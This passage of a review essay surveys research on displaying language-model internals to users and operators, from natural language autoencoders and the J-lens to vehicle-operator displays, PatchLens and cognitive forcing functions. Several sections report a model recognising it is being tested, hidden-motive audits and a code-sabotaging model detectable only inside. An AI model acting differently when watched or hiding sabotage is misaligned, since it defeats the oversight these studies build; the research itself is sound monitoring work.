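Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor together. The closer the reconstruction was to the original activation, the higher the score, so the descriptions had to carry more and more information about the activation. Nobody knows what the correct descriptions would be, but the training did not need them.

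The descriptions are much easier to read than a word list. When Claude was completing a couplet, they indicated that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". In the blackmail test, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing like that.

That sentence has a speaker, a feeling and a suspicion about other people's motives. But the verbalizer generated the words, including "feels" and "me". The activation may well contain information about an artificial scenario, while the first-person voice could come from how the verbalizer learned to write. The score can't show where the voice came from, because it measures how well the whole description helps the reconstructor. A false or overly dramatic sentence could remain if it carried some of the right information.

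Anthropic says the descriptions can be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but can't check a sentence about Claude's suspicions the same way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

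Rates across many cases are more convincing than single sentences. The descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised a test in 16 per cent of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, the rate was below 1 per cent. If the verbalizer tended to write about being tested regardless of the input, it should have done so in ordinary conversations too. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on descriptions that may be wrong.

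In another test, an automated or human investigator has to discover the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic reports success rates of 12 to 15 per cent with the descriptions and under 3 per cent without them, even when the investigator had other interpretability tools. That is a real improvement, but most investigations still failed.

Reactions to this release followed a similar pattern, though I found fewer of them. Anthropic promised in its subtitle to turn "Claude's thoughts into text". In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) agreed that the method works but objected that the announcement left out three structural problems.

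### Is "thought" the right word?

Much of the disagreement about both releases is over vocabulary. Most technical readers accept that "spider" was in Claude's activations and affected its answer, but they disagree about whether to say that Claude was thinking of a spider.

The best argument for saying that Claude was "thinking of a spider" is that the phrase is short and helps people make correct predictions. Someone who hears it can guess that replacing the thought with an ant will change the number of legs Claude gives. The alternative is to describe the component of an activation along a direction that, on average, raises the probability of a token, and few people could use that description to predict anything.

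Mental vocabulary can also suggest new experiments. If Claude reasons with words it might say, then changing what it would say about its reasoning should change how it behaves. Anthropic trained a model only on how it would respond if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed those words, most of the improvement disappeared. Nanda liked the experiment but thought that other theories could have inspired it, and warned that it is easy to read too much into a theory's successes in hindsight.

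The argument against calling these concepts "thoughts" is that people read more into the word than the experiments support. In the surveys on mind perception, attributions of thought and feeling tended to go together. "Claude's private thoughts" may therefore suggest suffering or resentment to someone who has read only that a model represents the word "fake". Nobody has tested this with the J-lens, but researchers could easily do so. They could show two groups the same list of words, call it "thoughts" for one group and "words the model is likely to use" for the other, and ask both what they believe about the model.

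Dehaene and Naccache recognise the danger of attributing too much depth to words, and argue that tools like the J-lens overcome it by examining what lies behind a model's output. They are right about the interventions, but the J-lens also produces words, and natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences, so the display can mislead a reader as easily as the chatbot's reply can.

Neutral terms already exist. Butlin and colleagues point out that "cognitive access" describes the same function without mentioning consciousness, and Nanda uses "working memory", a term most people readily apply to computers. I wouldn't ban "thinking", because in the spider example the experiments support nearly everything readers would expect from the word. "Damn" is harder to interpret. Anthropic's reading of it as a sign that Claude recognises its own lapse may be correct, but the word might also appear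 when Claude reads about somebody else's mistake, and the announcement doesn't include that comparison.

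## Engineers and operators who work with displays of machine internals

Operators supervise automated systems and step in when the systems err. They may have to decide quickly whether to act on a system's recommendation, so misreading a display can matter more for them than misreading a list of J-lens words does for a forum user. Military researchers were testing displays for operators years before chatbots showed any "thinking", and computer scientists have since run related experiments with engineers and members of the public. These studies mostly measured accuracy, trust and workload, so they provide evidence on whether seeing inside a system helps people do a job, but very little on whether it makes them uneasy.

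### Three levels of transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a guide to what an operator's display should contain. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014, drawing on a theory of how people such as pilots keep track of what is happening around them. A pilot might notice three enemy aircraft, work out what their positions mean, and predict whether they will attack. The SAT model applies the same steps to the software an operator supervises, called an agent.

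*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes three levels of transparency. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, such as the constraints and risks it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

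Suppose a clinic employs a nurse to check the chatbot's replies before patients see them. For the runner with the sore knee, level 1 would show the proposed advice to rest and see a physiotherapist. Level 2 would give the reasons, perhaps that the pain has lasted a week and the race is on Sunday. Level 3 might add that the pain will probably settle within a few weeks, but that the chatbot has no information on whether she has injured the knee before.

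The model's creators did not think every operator needs all of this. They suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, but nobody had tested this when Bhaskara wrote the review.

### Plan A or Plan B

The best-known test of the model is an experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). Participants played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative, and the participant had to choose one.

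Every participant used each of three versions of the display for eight missions. The basic version showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, using text and a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest version also marked what the agent was unsure of, for example by making a wedge transparent or adding a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

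Plan A was the wrong choice in three of the eight missions because the agent's calculations left out information such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report. Participants received this kind of information in messages. An operator who could see that the agent had chosen a plan for its speed might remember a message that made speed less important, while an operator who saw only the plan's name would have nothing to compare the message with.

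| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The figures for accepting and rejecting plans come from Bhaskara's account, which gives the first row as differences from the second. The last column combines the two figures across the five missions in which Plan A was right and the three in which it was wrong. Accepting Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions, and people who saw only the plans did little better.

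Seeing the system's reasoning helped operators both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad plans, which is the main reason to have an operator. Operators didn't reject more good plans as well, so the information didn't simply make them more suspicious.

Participants did not report a higher workload with the fuller displays, and they did not take measurably longer to decide. They also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, even though they rejected more of its bad advice. Their trust in how it analysed information did not change significantly. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because the information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

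### More information, mixed results

Other experiments have not reproduced this steady improvement from one level to the next. Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including Mercado's, and found that showing people an agent's reasoning generally improved their performance, but adding more information often didn't improve it further.

In one of these studies, by Wright and colleagues, an agent sometimes recommended changing a convoy's route. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the display also gave the time of the fog report, most of that benefit disappeared. It was unclear what participants should conclude from the time, such as whether an hour-old report of fog was still a good reason to change course.

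Showing uncertainty also had different effects in different experiments. Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation to ask participants what a robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants were best at understanding the robot's reasons and what was likely to happen next when the display included predicted outcomes. Adding uncertainty to that display didn't improve their understanding further, and trust was slightly lower. Mercado's participants had seen uncertainty without predicted outcomes, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other. But they make it hard to give a general rule about how much of level 3 to show.

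The statistical evidence is also less encouraging than Mercado's results. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes a pooled analysis of ten studies, which did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average in such studies. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because it could have helped with some of the studies' tasks and displays and hurt with others, and an average would hide both effects.

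Supporters of transparency might reply that a good display improves operators' performance by making them more aware of the situation. There is some evidence that awareness improves performance, but the evidence that displays improve awareness is weaker. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. In *The Effects of Agent Transparency on Human Interaction with an Autonomous Robotic Agent* (2015), people supervised a robot moving through simulated city streets. More information helped them adjust their trust appropriately without overloading them, but did not improve their awareness of the situation.

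The kind of explanation may also matter. Daronnat and colleagues (2022) found that explanations at the first level of situation awareness improved performance, while those at the second level increased trust. If that pattern is common, a display of an agent's reasoning could make operators trust the agent more without helping them catch its mistakes. In the experiment with logic problems, summaries of a model's reasoning similarly raised trust but not scores.

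### One bedroom, three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants guessed what apartments in New York had sold for. These experiments showed people the whole model, whereas operators in the vehicle experiments saw reasons and predictions that a designer had prepared.

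Participants had help from a simple model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added the results. One version used two features:

predicted price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Another model used eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the multipliers, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts and, for nearly all the apartments, the same prediction, so any difference in people's estimates should come from how the model looked. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

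People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction instead of adjusting it.

The model badly overpriced some apartments, including one with a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and couldn't account for how implausible three bathrooms are in an apartment of that size. Participants who could see the multipliers corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. But for a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who saw the multipliers also made worse estimates of the sale price.

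Most advocates of transparency would expect the opposite result. The screen showed the multiplier for bathrooms, and a moment's thought about it was enough to see why the prediction was too high.

### Why the formula hid the error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was information overload, since people busy with the multipliers may not have noticed that the apartment itself was strange. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants gave their final estimate with their earlier guess about the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who had seen the formula could guess the model's inflated price quite accurately, so the number in front of them was too high. The others seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they underestimated its prediction, and this lower number pulled them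 towards a more sensible estimate.

The third experiment fits both explanations. Participants estimated every price before seeing any model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the large errors. Perhaps they had already noticed the strange apartments, or perhaps their own first estimates now served as anchors.

This experiment also used a more direct measure of influence, called the weight of advice:

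weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved $100,000 of a possible $400,000, giving the prediction a weight of 0.25. Participants did not give significantly more weight to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

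In the last experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step, so participants had no guess to anchor on. Those who saw the model's formula still corrected its errors less than those who didn't, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

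The message clearly worked, but "overload" seems a strong word for the problem it solved. This experiment used only the two-feature model, so the visible version added little more than a couple of multipliers to the screen. A more specific explanation is that the formula directed people's attention. It contained bathrooms and floor area but not the number of bedrooms, which was what made the apartment odd. Participants who checked the model's working would have looked at the facts it used and missed the bedrooms. A price with visible arithmetic behind it may also have looked more justified. The red message would help in either case, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

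The researchers used the model's multipliers to design an apartment that would fool people. The multipliers showed that the model greatly overvalued extra bathrooms, which helped the researchers predict where it would make an error. Yet seeing the same multipliers made participants less likely to catch that error. The researchers' task was closer to an engineer's than an operator's, because they had plenty of time and were looking for the model's failures, with no apartment to price.

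### Data scientists who trusted the chart

Engineers don't always use such displays well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven people with machine learning experience at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had hidden several common faults in the data, which came from the 1994 US census.

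Each participant had one of two widely used tools. The first was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = contribution of age + contribution of education + contribution of working hours + …

Each contribution has its own chart, so a user can see how the score changes with age alone. The other tool, SHAP, works on models too complicated to break down this way. It divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a method from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly.

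Kaur and colleagues replaced the real ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average for the whole dataset. This is a common way to fill in missing values, but here it made 38-year-olds look unusually prosperous and produced an obvious spike in the chart. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

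Only one participant spotted that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular, including one who reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

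Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. The personality-chart experiments lacked this kind of check, which shows what people do when a display is wrong. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion.

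Overall, about two-thirds of respondents leaned towards deploying the model. The decision was hypothetical and they could not explore the data, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But many also misunderstood the charts. Each chart had an axis showing a score, and for any given chart, no more than 6 per cent of respondents could accurately explain what the score meant. About half got it entirely wrong, often taking it for the model's prediction.

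People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts a little more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though experience was only weakly linked to doubts about the model. Users of the additive model answered more questions correctly than users of SHAP, and with less mental effort. A simpler relationship between a model and its chart seems to make the chart easier to read, which is discouraging for anyone charting a large language model.

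### Changing a 70-billion-parameter model by hand

Language models are far more complicated inside than a model of incomes, but people can now examine them without writing code. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that lets people without AI training look inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and alter what it is doing.

PatchLens uses the logit lens to fill a grid with words. Each row is a token of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell shows the word that the lens ranks highest there. A user can enter two unfinished sentences, one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about the Colosseum, and compare the grids. They can then drag a cell from the first grid onto the second. The software runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with the activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt:

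activation at the chosen layer and token = activation from the other prompt

Researchers call this activation patching. In the website's main example, the user moves a cell from layer 20, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. The model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome".

Anthropic's spider experiment changed only the amounts of two word directions in an activation, whereas patching replaces the entire activation, including everything the displayed words don't capture. So the change from "Rome" to "Paris" shows that something in that activation affected the answer, but not that "France" was the part that mattered. A learner who has just read "France" in the cell and dragged it across could easily miss this.

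Lincroft and colleagues tested the site with 61 adults from an online recruitment service. None had a formal background in AI, though most used it several times a week. Thirty-two randomly chosen participants used PatchLens with a guided tutorial, and the other 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive website that explains the parts of a language model. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and lets people change the text and settings but not the activations.

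| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly (out of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, median (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The knowledge result is inconclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so people may have learned somewhat less with PatchLens but are very unlikely to have learned much more. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had introduced. The Transformer Explainer group also began with more interest in AI. Nobody took the test beforehand, so it can't show how much either group learned.

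People who used PatchLens scored lower than the others but rated their own understanding about as highly. The differences in scores and ratings are both too small to be sure of. Still, a display that makes people feel well informed without improving their understanding would be a poor choice for an operator.

The difference in prompts is much clearer. One participant adapted a tutorial example to test whether the model remembered earlier conversations, asking it to name a favourite kind of pet that the participant claimed to have mentioned before. But each unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggested that people try their own prompt, and the site shows nothing until someone runs one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. The result may therefore be due more to the tutorial than to curiosity aroused by seeing activations.

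The two groups struggled with different things. In their written comments, 35 per cent of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10 per cent of the other group. Jargon or missing background knowledge drew complaints from 10 per cent of PatchLens users and 45 per cent of the other group. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and still wasn't sure it had worked. This is a problem for this kind of tool because a beginner can't tell whether a patch that changes nothing is a genuine result or is due to a badly chosen prompt or a software fault.

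Seeing the machinery evidently doesn't stop people from describing it in mental terms. In the favourable comments about the grid, one participant liked seeing all the possibilities that the AI "ran through to create a response", and another liked the breakdown of "how the AI thinks about each following word". These may just be convenient ways of talking, but they resemble how the forum reader interpreted Qwen's word lists, treating successive layers as a train of thought.

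An earlier workshop for PatchLens produced more caution. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. One entered a list of pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:", and found "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, though the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student doubted whether a few such results could support firm conclusions about the model, even though this one could easily be read as the model secretly thinking women can't be pilots. Another student, who had a computer science background, felt they understood language models "a lot less" after the workshop.

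### Which results carry over to language models

PatchLens is the only one of these studies to use a large language model, but its participants were learning rather than supervising and had no bad answers to catch. A clinic that wants its nurse to check the chatbot would have to rely on the vehicle and apartment studies for evidence about supervision.

Mercado's result is the hardest to apply to language models because it depended on a display that was always accurate. When the display gave speed as the reason for a plan, speed was the reason, and the operator could check it against the commander's message. A language model's reasoning trace may be unfaithful, and if it leaves out the real reason for the advice, the nurse can't object to that reason. An unfaithful trace could do more harm than no trace, because it would make a bad recommendation look well considered.

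Some levels of the SAT model are therefore harder to provide for a language model than others. Software can accurately record much of level 1, such as which files an AI agent has opened or which messages it has sent. Level 2 would have to come from traces, probes or decoded words, all of which can mislead. Level 3 is difficult because the probability a model can easily supply is that of its next token, not the probability that its advice is sound. Mercado's participants learned that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, and that kind of uncertainty is much more useful.

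The agent in that experiment was also wrong in three out of eight missions. Operators who see that many errors have good reason to keep checking, but those supervising a more reliable system may stop.

The apartment result probably carries over better, because it concerns human attention and doesn't depend on the model being simple. Suppose the runner mentions at the end of her message that her calf has been swollen since a long flight, which can be a sign of a blood clot and means she should see a doctor urgently. A nurse who reads the message carefully would probably notice, but one who also has to check a personality chart, a list of decoded words and a reasoning trace about knees might well miss it, for much the same reason that people missed the third bathroom.

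But a language model can also go wrong in ways that nobody could detect from the conversation. With Anthropic's code-sabotaging model, the warning words were in the J-space, and an operator who saw only the coding request would have had no reason for concern. In the apartment experiments, participants could already see everything they needed to catch the error, so those experiments can't show how much a display helps when the warning sign is only inside the model. A panel could make nurses worse at noticing unusual patients while still helping them notice when the model is behaving strangely.

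Kaur's findings about misread charts should apply at least as strongly to language models. Data scientists misunderstood a score even though it came with a tutorial and the model used familiar inputs such as age and education. The percentage beside a probe's prediction and the ranking of a decoded word are no easier to explain, and the software behind them may also seem trustworthy because a well-known company released it. People who specialise in language models may be more careful, as Nanda was about the J-lens, but an operator in a clinic is unlikely to have that background.

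Activation patching lets people test an interpretation instead of just reading one. Several of the philosophy students asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens displayed. A nurse with a queue of replies to approve has no time to run such experiments, but an engineer investigating why the chatbot missed the swollen calf could change the message, patch activations from one version to another and repeat the test on many similar conversations.

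## Designing and testing a display of internals

A clinic that wants its nurse to see inside a chatbot has to decide what to show her. The display could describe the chatbot itself or what it infers about the patient, in sentences or in a chart. It could report what the chatbot "thinks" or give a classifier's output. The clinic also has to decide how often the readings update and whether the nurse can change them. Earlier designers made very different choices.

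| Display | Whose state | Form | Wording | When it changes | What the user can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | The user's, as the model represents it | Labels and percentages | Demographic categories | After each message | The profile |
| First personality chart | The chatbot's | Round chart | Personality traits | With a new system prompt | Nothing directly |
| Second personality chart, updating version | The chatbot's | Round chart, history and alerts | Personality traits | After each message | Nothing directly |
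| Cox's "thinking" panel | The chatbot's, but written to order | Sentences | Values and intentions | Before each reply | Nothing |
| PatchLens | The model's | Grid of words | Decoded words | When the user runs a prompt | Activations |

These displays differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell from separate studies which design choice affected users' reactions. For example, some TalkTuner users said they were uncomfortable. Users of the personality charts did not report discomfort, but the researchers never asked them about it.

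### The chatbot's state or the user's

The best evidence on unease concerns displays of what a system infers about its user. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences about themselves. A language model had drawn these from their chat histories rather than from activations, but they were the same kind of unstated conclusion that TalkTuner displays. The users were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

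Comfort was lowest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 1.74 for the 23 such inferences, 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.82 for the 82 that people rated lowest on both. One woman, reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her earlier conversations.

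Designers may not be able to make an inference less intrusive, but they can make it easier to understand. The interface in this study linked each inference to the messages behind it. TalkTuner has no such link, and a probe doesn't supply one. The runner with the sore knee might mind "older adult, 71%" less if she could see that it came from her mention of a physiotherapist. This is only a guess, because the study had no comparison group without the links.

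Greater accuracy would remove only some of the discomfort. Participants gave low comfort ratings to 22 inferences that they considered wrong and to 15 that they considered right. They also thought that 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know. Comfort also depended on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside software acted on it. A panel that displays a profile should therefore also list who else receives it.

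There is much less evidence on how people feel about seeing the chatbot's own state. The personality charts brought users' ratings closer to the calculated scores, but those scores may not match how the chatbot behaves. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to see either the chatbot's state or its picture of them, so the claim that seeing its picture of them is more unsettling is still an inference.

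### Text, charts and updates

No one appears to have shown the same reading to one group as a sentence and to another as a chart, so Viégas and Wattenberg's argument for plain dials has not been directly tested. A sentence is easier to understand than a chart, but it usually has a subject and a verb, which make it easy to imagine someone behind it.

In the second personality-chart study, calibration was slightly better with the updating chart than with the fixed one. A later version of the paper, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), adds accounts of individual participants that help explain how a fixed chart can fail.

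Participant P146 saw a fixed chart on which the chatbot was very slightly empathetic (+0.08). When P146 changed the subject to retirement savings, the chatbot's empathy score fell to −0.65 and stayed low for the next nine turns, but the chart didn't change. P146 noticed from the replies that the chatbot seemed uncaring, and rated it −0.7. Participant P234 used the fixed chart as a guide and rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic (+0.5), although its score had been strongly on the honest side for 10 of 13 turns. These cases suggest that an out-of-date chart does most harm to the people who trust it, but they involve only two people, whom the researchers chose because their errors were at opposite ends of the range.

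People found the fixed chart clearer than the updating one. The updating version also had a history panel and alerts, and the researchers tested all of these together, so the small improvement could have come from the alerts, for example, rather than from the moving chart. A clinic that uses a fixed chart should at least print when the software took the reading and what text it covered.

### Inspecting, steering and editing

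Huang and colleagues propose a design space for interfaces that let people work with a model's internals. They classify each interface by how the user interacts with it, which part of the model it gives access to, what that part represents and what the interface is for. The part might be an activation or a whole circuit, representing a concept, a behaviour or information about the user.

They distinguish three kinds of interaction. Inspecting means reading an internal state without changing it. Steering means pushing the model's behaviour in some direction, usually by an adjustable amount. Editing means making a targeted change to a particular representation or to the model's weights. The personality charts only let people inspect, whereas TalkTuner also lets them steer. PatchLens isn't among the eleven interfaces they classify, but dragging an activation from one prompt to another is probably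 a form of editing.

Of those eleven, only TalkTuner and the two personality charts are for ordinary users. Huang and colleagues use the scheme to look for combinations that nobody has built, such as an auditing tool for recruiters that traces whether a candidate's name or university affected a recommendation. The scheme is less helpful for laying out a screen, because its dimensions don't include wording or update frequency, and it discusses charts and grids separately from them.

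The evidence for letting people correct a display comes mainly from what they say they want. TalkTuner users liked its controls, but the researchers didn't measure how much the controls reduced discomfort. Some of Monteiro's participants wanted to tell the system when it was wrong, for example when it had mistaken a single request for a habit. Others didn't mind the system making an accurate inference but wanted to restrict its use, which an "edit profile" button wouldn't let them do.

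People may also like a control that does nothing. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which people were more satisfied with a news feed when they had fake controls over it. Designers therefore need to check that a correction changes the chatbot's replies as intended and changes nothing else. TalkTuner's "low" status setting, for example, also shortened a ten-day holiday to eight days. A clinic would have good reason to let its nurse report a wrong profile but leave steering to the engineers, who can test for side effects.

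### "Believes" and "wants"

Huang and colleagues warn that displays can encourage the anthropomorphism they are meant to reduce. If software translates an activation into a sentence about what the model "believes" or "wants", people may mistake a statistical pattern for an intention. They suggest describing internals in terms of algorithms and computation instead. They acknowledge that whether this would reduce anthropomorphism is an empirical question, and they don't report testing it.

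The nearest experiments varied how people heard about AI, rather than the wording of a display. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), most of the 815 participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version that described the technology in human terms, referring for example to how models "think" where the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared changes in people's views on 13 measures, such as whether AI would replace doctors and whether humans might lose control of it. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

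A separate group that read warnings about catastrophic risks became much more negative about AI's effect on society, so people's views could change in a single session. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024), an earlier survey of 954 people, similarly found that human-sounding product descriptions made no overall difference to trust.

A display worded as beliefs seems most likely to affect mind attribution, which neither experiment measured. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 470 people. They watched either a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 2.76 after the companion video and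 2.40 in the other groups. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 604 people nine months later.

The machine and tool videos did not reduce mind attribution below that of people who watched no video. If displays work the same way, mental wording could strengthen the impression of a mind, while computational wording would leave it unchanged. A label such as "classifier output" therefore probably won't change the mind of someone who already thinks the chatbot has feelings.

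The videos also differed in what they claimed about language models, whereas Hou's articles differed only in language. This may be why one experiment found an effect and the other didn't. The main reason to use computational wording is therefore accuracy. "Age classifier output: older adult" describes what the software did, while "the chatbot believes you are an older adult" adds a claim that nobody has tested. However, some people won't know what a classifier is, so the computational wording won't help them.

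### Details on request

Progressive disclosure means showing people a simple version first and giving more detail when they ask for it. Huang and colleagues recommend it for displays of internals, and it would clearly suit the four panels beside the runner's conversation. She could see one line about her presumed age and click to find out where it came from.

Springer and Whittaker developed their version of the idea from two studies of the E-meter, a web page that used a simple model to judge how positive or negative people's writing was. The model added up scores for individual words. One version of the page showed only an overall gauge. The other also highlighted each word in a colour that showed how the model had scored it.

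Before using the E-meter, the 74 people included in the analysis expected the version with highlighted words to be slightly more accurate. After using both versions, half preferred each one. Some found the highlighting distracting, although a questionnaire showed no difference in workload. Others disliked its mistakes. One person's most negative thought was the word "isolated", which the E-meter had marked as unimportant.

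Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said, incorrectly, that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same word scores. The simple display hid the model's limits, and people assumed the model had an ability it lacked.

For the second study, the researchers interviewed twelve students. Half of them could see the highlighted words only after they finished writing, by clicking "How was this rating calculated?" Even correct details confused some students. Several didn't understand why the model scored the word "I" as slightly negative, although other research has linked frequent use of it to low mood. Some also expected the gauge to reflect the number of green and red words, but a single strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones. One student worked this out after looking more closely.

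Springer and Whittaker concluded that people may benefit from simple feedback at first, so that they can form a rough idea of how a system works and refine it later. Their interviews offer some support for this, but the study did not measure whether people understood the system better when they received the details later. They also suggested that designers might hide possible errors in early feedback, which is risky for an operator. A nurse, for example, can do without the name of the layer that a probe reads, but she needs a warning that the probe is often wrong, even if the screen has room for nothing else.

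### A judgment before the reading

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept a computer's suggestion. The most direct kind makes them commit to their own judgment first. This should work well for displays of internals, because a smooth reasoning trace or a large percentage can easily stop people from forming their own view.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested forcing functions with 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to make it healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

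| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions made people significantly less likely to follow bad advice, but on meals where the advice was bad, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with immediate explanations. The three kinds of forcing function did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing first over a delay or a button.

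A more recent experiment tested something closer to the text that chatbots display. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and another group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental load. Doing both was no better, and may have been worse. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a clinic that asked its staff to choose would probably end up with the less effective option.

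The nurse could use a short version of this. Before the panels appear, the screen could display the question "Does anything in the patient's message need urgent attention?" She would then have to read the message, including the part about the swollen calf, before a personality chart could distract her. When the panels appear, a second question about what the chatbot has assumed could help her notice that it treated the knee as the only problem.

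This approach may have a disadvantage when the warning sign is only inside the model. A nurse who has already decided that a reply looks fine might dismiss an alarm about it. None of these experiments tested this.

### What an alarm should say

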